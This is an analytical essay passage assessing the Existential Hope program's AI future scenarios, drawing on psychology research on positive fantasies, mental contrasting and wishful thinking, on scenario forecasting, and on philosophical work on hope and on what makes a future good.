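In the experiment closest to real life, students wrote about the coming week. One group had to imagine everything going really well, while the other wrote down its thoughts and daydreams. Immediately afterward, the first group felt less energetic than the second, scoring 2.3 out of 5 against 3.0. A week later, the 40 students who came back rated how well they had coped, and those from the first group gave lower ratings. Without any prompting, 95% of the second group had mentioned a problem or doubted that the week would be wonderful, compared with 44% of the students told to be positive. So people may normally think about obstacles on their own, and an instruction to be positive may stop them.

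The samples were small and several results only just reached statistical significance, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fantasies about high heels or a $200 prize may also affect people differently from fantasies about humanity's future. But Kappes and Oettingen found in a fourth experiment that fantasies drained more energy when they concerned a more pressing need. If that holds generally, pleasant scenarios could be most relaxing for the people who care most about the future. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) say that fantasies reduce effort at least when the way to the goal is challenging, as it certainly is for making advanced AI safe.

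### Mental contrasting and its catch

Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines the future she wants and then what stands in its way. A student who wants to pass an exam might picture opening the results, then picture the obstacle she has to overcome, such as the phone that distracts her every evening. Researchers often add an if-then plan, such as "if I sit down to study, then I will put my phone in another room".

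Wang, Wang and Gai (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, combined 24 studies of this pairing outside the laboratory, with 15,907 participants. The pairing improved people's progress toward their goals by an average of 0.34 standard deviations, or 0.24 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because they found little effect. Cross and Sheffield (2019), in *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change*, found a similar effect on health among 1,528 people, 0.28 standard deviations at up to four weeks.

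Two studies of online courses contributed 87% of the participants in the analysis by Wang and colleagues, and their effects were 0.09 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero. Many of the smaller studies found effects of around 0.5. Sessions with an experimenter also worked better than written exercises, with effects of 0.47 and 0.28 respectively. Existential Hope offers a free online course with a worksheet, which resembles the formats that had the smallest effects.

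However, mental contrasting makes people's commitment depend on how likely they think success is. Thinking about the obstacle makes them more determined if they think they will probably succeed, but tends to make them postpone or abandon the goal if they think success is unlikely. For most goals this is useful, because it frees people from hopeless projects. A man who realizes that he will never play professional football can pursue something else.

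Mental contrasting could badly discourage a person who thinks catastrophe is probable. Suppose an AI safety researcher puts humanity's chance of a good future at 10%. Picturing that future and then thinking about the obstacles should make her less committed to it. Yet she may have excellent reasons to continue. If her field could raise the chance to 11%, the expected value of the future would rise by a tenth (counting failure as worth nothing), and few other careers offer anything comparable. If these experiments are a guide, her motivation depends on her chance of success, even though her reason to work is the difference she can make to that chance.

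She could avoid the problem by becoming more optimistic about humanity's chances, but she would need evidence for that. Choosing a smaller goal is safer. She may think a good future is unlikely and still be 70% sure that she can finish a test for deception in a particular AI model by spring. Contrasting that goal with its obstacles should strengthen her commitment. The good future can remain her reason for choosing the work.

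People might not need to start with a positive vision. Oettingen, Mayer and colleagues (2005) report in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* that mental contrasting also works with a feared future, if people contrast it with the good things in the present that stand in its way. Here too, commitment depended on people's expectations of success. Someone afraid of an engineered pandemic could picture it, think of the laboratories that now detect new diseases, and decide to help keep them running.

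In the final assignment of Existential Hope's course, participants describe a crisis and criticize the world they have imagined. Like mental contrasting, this makes them think about difficulties after imagining something attractive, so it protects them from pure fantasy better than a hopeful meme would. But the crisis happens in the imagined future, and participants also have to say how people overcame it, so they can enjoy the solution along with everything else. In mental contrasting, people think about an obstacle they face now and have not yet overcome.

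The question about what could prevent her world from coming about is closer to what Oettingen has in mind, but it concerns a barrier for society as a whole, and in the course she names one thing that *somebody* could do today. In a version based on the experiments, the participant would say what she herself could do this month, how likely she thinks she is to manage it, and what will probably get in her way. If she thought her chances were poor, she would choose something smaller before making an if-then plan.

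## Whether the program is wishful thinking

A vision can motivate people and still mislead them. Someone who calls Existential Hope wishful thinking might mean that people believe its visions because they want them to come true, that its scenarios are too detailed to be likely, or that its futures would disappoint even if humanity reached them. The main arguments for these complaints are about hope, forecasting or AI in general. The most specific objections to the program's own work come from a reader of AI Pathways who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum.

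### Believing what one wants

This suspicion of hope goes back at least to ancient Greece, where writers often treated hope as an attitude of people who know too little or give in easily to wishful thinking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017). Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. These figures are consistent with wishful thinking, but they don't show that desire shaped the predictions, as Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. The two groups may have heard different things about the candidates, and some people may have backed Roosevelt because he looked like the winner. To test whether desire affects predictions, researchers have to change what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

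In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) tested whether people think an outcome is more likely when they want it. They showed people a jar of beads in two colors and asked how likely they were to draw one of the colors at random. People gave no higher estimates when that color would win them money than when it would lose them money. Other participants read stories about contests, such as two parents fighting for custody of a child. Details that made one parent more appealing didn't make readers think that parent was more likely to win. Readers showed a slight effect only when the researchers promised them money if a particular contestant won.

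Krizan and Windschitl combined the experiments on this question and found a more complicated pattern. In a typical experiment, people learn what share of a deck is marked and whether a marked card will win or lose them money, then predict whether they will draw one. Across 12 samples with 841 people, the odds of predicting a marked card were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. At those odds, someone who predicts an unwanted card half the time would predict a wanted one about 69% of the time. But when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a yes or no, desire made almost no difference (0.01 standard deviations). For events outside games of chance, such as competitions and stock prices, desire had a small effect (0.20), but that estimate comes from only five samples with inconsistent results.

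*Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), by the same two psychologists, gives the likely explanation that people who have to guess tend to guess optimistically. In later experiments, desire had almost no effect on people's answers to trivia questions unless the questions were so hard that both answers seemed equally plausible.

Questions about humanity's long-term future are more like those very hard trivia questions than like a deck with a known number of marked cards. Someone who predicts a card also has a reason to be careful, because she soon learns whether she was right, while nobody will check her opinion of the next century for a long time. So the small effects in the laboratory may understate the problem. Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that when desire affects people's estimates, it does so by influencing which evidence comes to mind. Someone who gets all her news of the future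 from hopeful podcasts could end up with the same bias.

Fear may produce more wishful thinking than desire does. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to say which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One pattern meant they might get a mild electric shock or lose money. Their answers couldn't change that, and they earned a bonus for being right, yet they were worse at recognizing the threatening pattern than the harmless one. The difference was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. It disappeared when people stood to gain money instead of losing it, which may explain why earlier experiments, most of which offered prizes, had mixed results.

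Existential risk combines a terrible outcome with ambiguous evidence, so these results suggest people will be prone to wishful thinking about it. A frightened reader might find relief in a scenario where AI stays aligned. But the same fear could lead someone who has never heard of Existential Hope to decide the danger is exaggerated. In one of the experiments, bigger bonuses for accuracy reduced the bias, because people could take longer over the pattern and learn more from it. That is a reason to prefer scenarios that readers can investigate.

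These experiments all concern outcomes that people can't influence. A runner who wants to win will train harder, so her desire gives her some reason to expect a better result. Humanity's future is partly like the runner's race, since people who want a good future may work for it. But one person's effort changes the odds very little, so a person would be wrong to think humanity much safer just because she cares.

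Philosophers who defend hope argue instead that a hopeful person doesn't have to expect success. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard account, to hope for something is to desire it and believe it possible. An optimist also believes it likely. A patient can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. Dentsoras (2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Downie, who included "improbable" outcomes among the things people can hope for.

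Hope can still be unreasonable. Moellendorf argues in *Hope and Reasons* that people may hope only if they have adequate reasons to. Thomas Aquinas thought hope could give people energy for difficult tasks, but he also noticed that it can come from drunkenness, or from inexperience, which hides the obstacles. Some philosophers add that a hopeful person must see a way the good outcome could actually happen, and AI Pathways tries to supply one.

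This reply is a better defense of the attitude than of decisions based on it. Suppose a funder must choose between a project to keep AI systems as tools and a project to make autonomous ones safer. She needs to know how likely each is to work, but "possible" covers everything from a near certainty to one chance in a million.

### Too many details

Suppose a scenario needs ten independent events to happen, each with an 80% chance. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If each has a 90% chance, it is still only about 35%.

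Detail can make a story feel more likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. In the same way, "Batteries became so cheap that most towns own microgrids" may sound more convincing than "Most towns own microgrids", though the first is true in fewer possible futures.

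The ten-step calculation can also underestimate a scenario's chances. One success often makes the next more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is about 50%. And a scenario can be mostly right even if some details don't come true. With ten independent steps at 80%, there is a 68% chance that at least eight will happen. In the d/acc scenario, microgrids could work even if nobody started a seed cooperative. But the Tool AI scenario can't happen unless people refrain from building highly autonomous systems.

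The program's main defense is that its scenarios are aids to planning. The Foresight Institute describes each one as "plausible given specific conditions", and a conditional claim can be sound even if the conditions are unlikely to be met. An office can practice for a fire without expecting one. The Future of Life Institute introduced the scenarios as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI" when Erkers discussed them on its podcast, so the program isn't hiding that the world may be heading elsewhere. But whether AI Pathways helps people plan still depends on whether its conditions could be met and would lead where Petrini and Erkers think.

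### Objections to AI Pathways

A forum commenter was surprised that nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred Tool AI. In the commenter's own surveys, banning AI agents had little support on LessWrong and got one vote out of 39 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter acknowledged that the survey question implied a permanent ban, and the project team replied that Tool AI was mostly meant to be temporary.

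The views of thirty-nine forum users are poor evidence of what the public would accept, and experts' preferences are poor evidence of what companies will do. The team's reply addresses the objection that nobody wants a permanent ban, but a temporary one would be about as hard to enforce. While it lasted, it would have to restrain every company and government able to build agents, and each would have a reason to build them before the others did.

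This becomes harder as businesses rely more on agents, which are much more common now than when the reports came out. A society that wanted Tool AI could have held back from adopting agents then, but now it would have to take them away from businesses that already use them. Governments have withdrawn useful products before, such as leaded gasoline, but the scenario would need to explain what persuaded them to withdraw agents. A looser version, in which agents do long tasks under close supervision, may now be easier to achieve than the original.

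When Anthony Aguirre tested the scenario on the podcast, he discussed legal liability, which could matter a great deal here. If the maker of an autonomous agent had to pay for any damage it did, companies would have more reason to sell tools instead. Aguirre knows the subject well, but a skeptic with no connection to the report or the program's funder would have been a harder test.

On d/acc, the commenter's main objection was that batteries are "prohibitively expensive for days worth of storage". A community can recover some of the cost by storing power when it is cheap and using it when it is expensive. If power costs $30 per megawatt-hour at midday and $90 in the evening, a kilowatt-hour of storage filled and emptied every day earns about $22 a year, ignoring losses. Storage kept full for a rare three-day blackout earns nothing this way, so the profits that pay for the first few hours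 of backup may not pay for the third day. The commenter suggested cheaper methods, such as pumping water uphill, but these work best on a large scale, so they are less suitable for a small community.

The commenter also thought that container farms would be very inefficient if they relied on artificial light, and that most scientists would rather specialize than divide their careers among several kinds of work. But the commenter agreed that the most successful energy projects would sell services to the main grid. These objections would require changes to the d/acc scenario but wouldn't ruin it. Detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, but the objections show that it also makes the scenario easier to correct.

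The forecasting questions on Metaculus could help in the same way, since they let outsiders estimate the probability of each milestone. A forecast of 5% would show readers which step most needs explaining, without making the scenario useless. Multiplying the forecasts together would be a mistake, however, because the milestones affect one another. The Foresight Institute also offered $5,000 to the eight people who contributed the best comments on the questions. The prize encouraged good arguments, which are useful, but it didn't reward accurate forecasts.

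### Whether the futures would be good

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that a future most people would call wonderful could still fall far short of what is possible. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, begins with an argument that supports Existential Hope. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future it can expect if it survives is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. On these numbers, improving the future could add 36 times as much value as ensuring survival. MacAskill admits that improving the future is probably harder, and he calls this the strongest argument against his view.

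Very good futures may be only a small share of the possible ones, which is a problem for hopeful visions. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, war has ended and nature has recovered. They argue that even this society could lose most of its potential value through one serious moral mistake. For example, people might own and mistreat vast numbers of conscious digital beings without noticing that anything was wrong. They suggest thinking of the future's value as several factors multiplied together. If a society scores 100% on four factors and 10% on a fifth, its average score is 82%, but its value is only 10% of the maximum.

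Their conclusion depends heavily on how they measure value. On their scale, a future is less than half as good as a near-best one if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin flip between the near-best one and extinction. Many people would choose the common-sense utopia over the coin flip, and they can reasonably conclude that it is more than half as good as a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their view isn't intuitively obvious. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow.

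People can still hit a small target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. This seems to favor a program that gives people something to aim at. But engineers could tell whether an aircraft flew, while people disagree about what would make a future good. MacAskill thinks committing to a particular vision today would be "a great mistake". He prefers to aim for what he calls "viatopia", a condition from which society can guide itself toward the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and many futures would remain open.

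By this standard, the program's later work is better than some of its earlier visions. Tool AI appeals to people largely because it keeps options open, and d/acc spreads power among many groups. "Good Singularity", with its single system for establishing the truth, would be dangerous if the people running that system were wrong.

Visions can also do harm, even if they are never realized, by making other choices seem impossible. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by three influential voices on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and wants an international "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects abundance if governments leave markets alone. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present-day harms, wants the communities that AI affects to help decide what to build and whether to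 build it at all. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt one radical remedy, and that this narrows the policies governments consider. They would rather governments watch what AI does in practice and adjust.

Their criticism wasn't aimed at Existential Hope, and because it draws on only one text from each camp, it is more an interpretation than a measurement. They also say they don't explain how such ideas reach policymakers. The program avoids the worst of the problem by offering two different scenarios and inviting objections to both. But most of the 26 people credited on AI Pathways are technologists and researchers, so a fairly narrow group still chooses which futures to describe.

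### Optimism that takes the dangers seriously

The physicist Michael Nielsen worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt that he should have, and considered changing careers or taking his book about neural networks offline. This personal crisis led him to ask, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), how civilization can enjoy the benefits of science while providing enough safety to flourish. He thinks an optimist has to face the fact that the same knowledge often makes both the benefits and the dangers possible.

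Nielsen's main worry is what he calls "recipes for ruin", instructions that are simple and cheap to follow and would let a small group do catastrophic damage, for instance by starting a deadly pandemic. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that people will eventually discover some if science continues under existing institutions, and that superintelligent AI would speed this up. He admits that this is partly an intuition. He also doubts that disagreement comes simply from wishful thinking. He suggests that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much undiscovered power the physical world holds, so thoughtful people can reach opposite conclusions.

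If Nielsen is right, keeping AI under human control isn't enough, because a perfectly obedient system could help a cult or a dictator do enormous harm. This is a problem for the Tool AI scenario. Limiting a system's autonomy makes it less likely to act against its users' wishes, but a tool that helps a biologist design a vaccine might also help someone else design a pathogen.

The d/acc scenario has a better answer, at least for some dangers. Nielsen points out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends on what else people have built by the time they discover it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to one that is already immune. Developing defenses first could therefore make some discoveries much less dangerous. But he also thinks some recipes may have no defense, and that the only protection would be to suppress the research leading to them. A decentralized society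 would then need a way to stop that research everywhere without creating the kind of central power that d/acc is meant to avoid.
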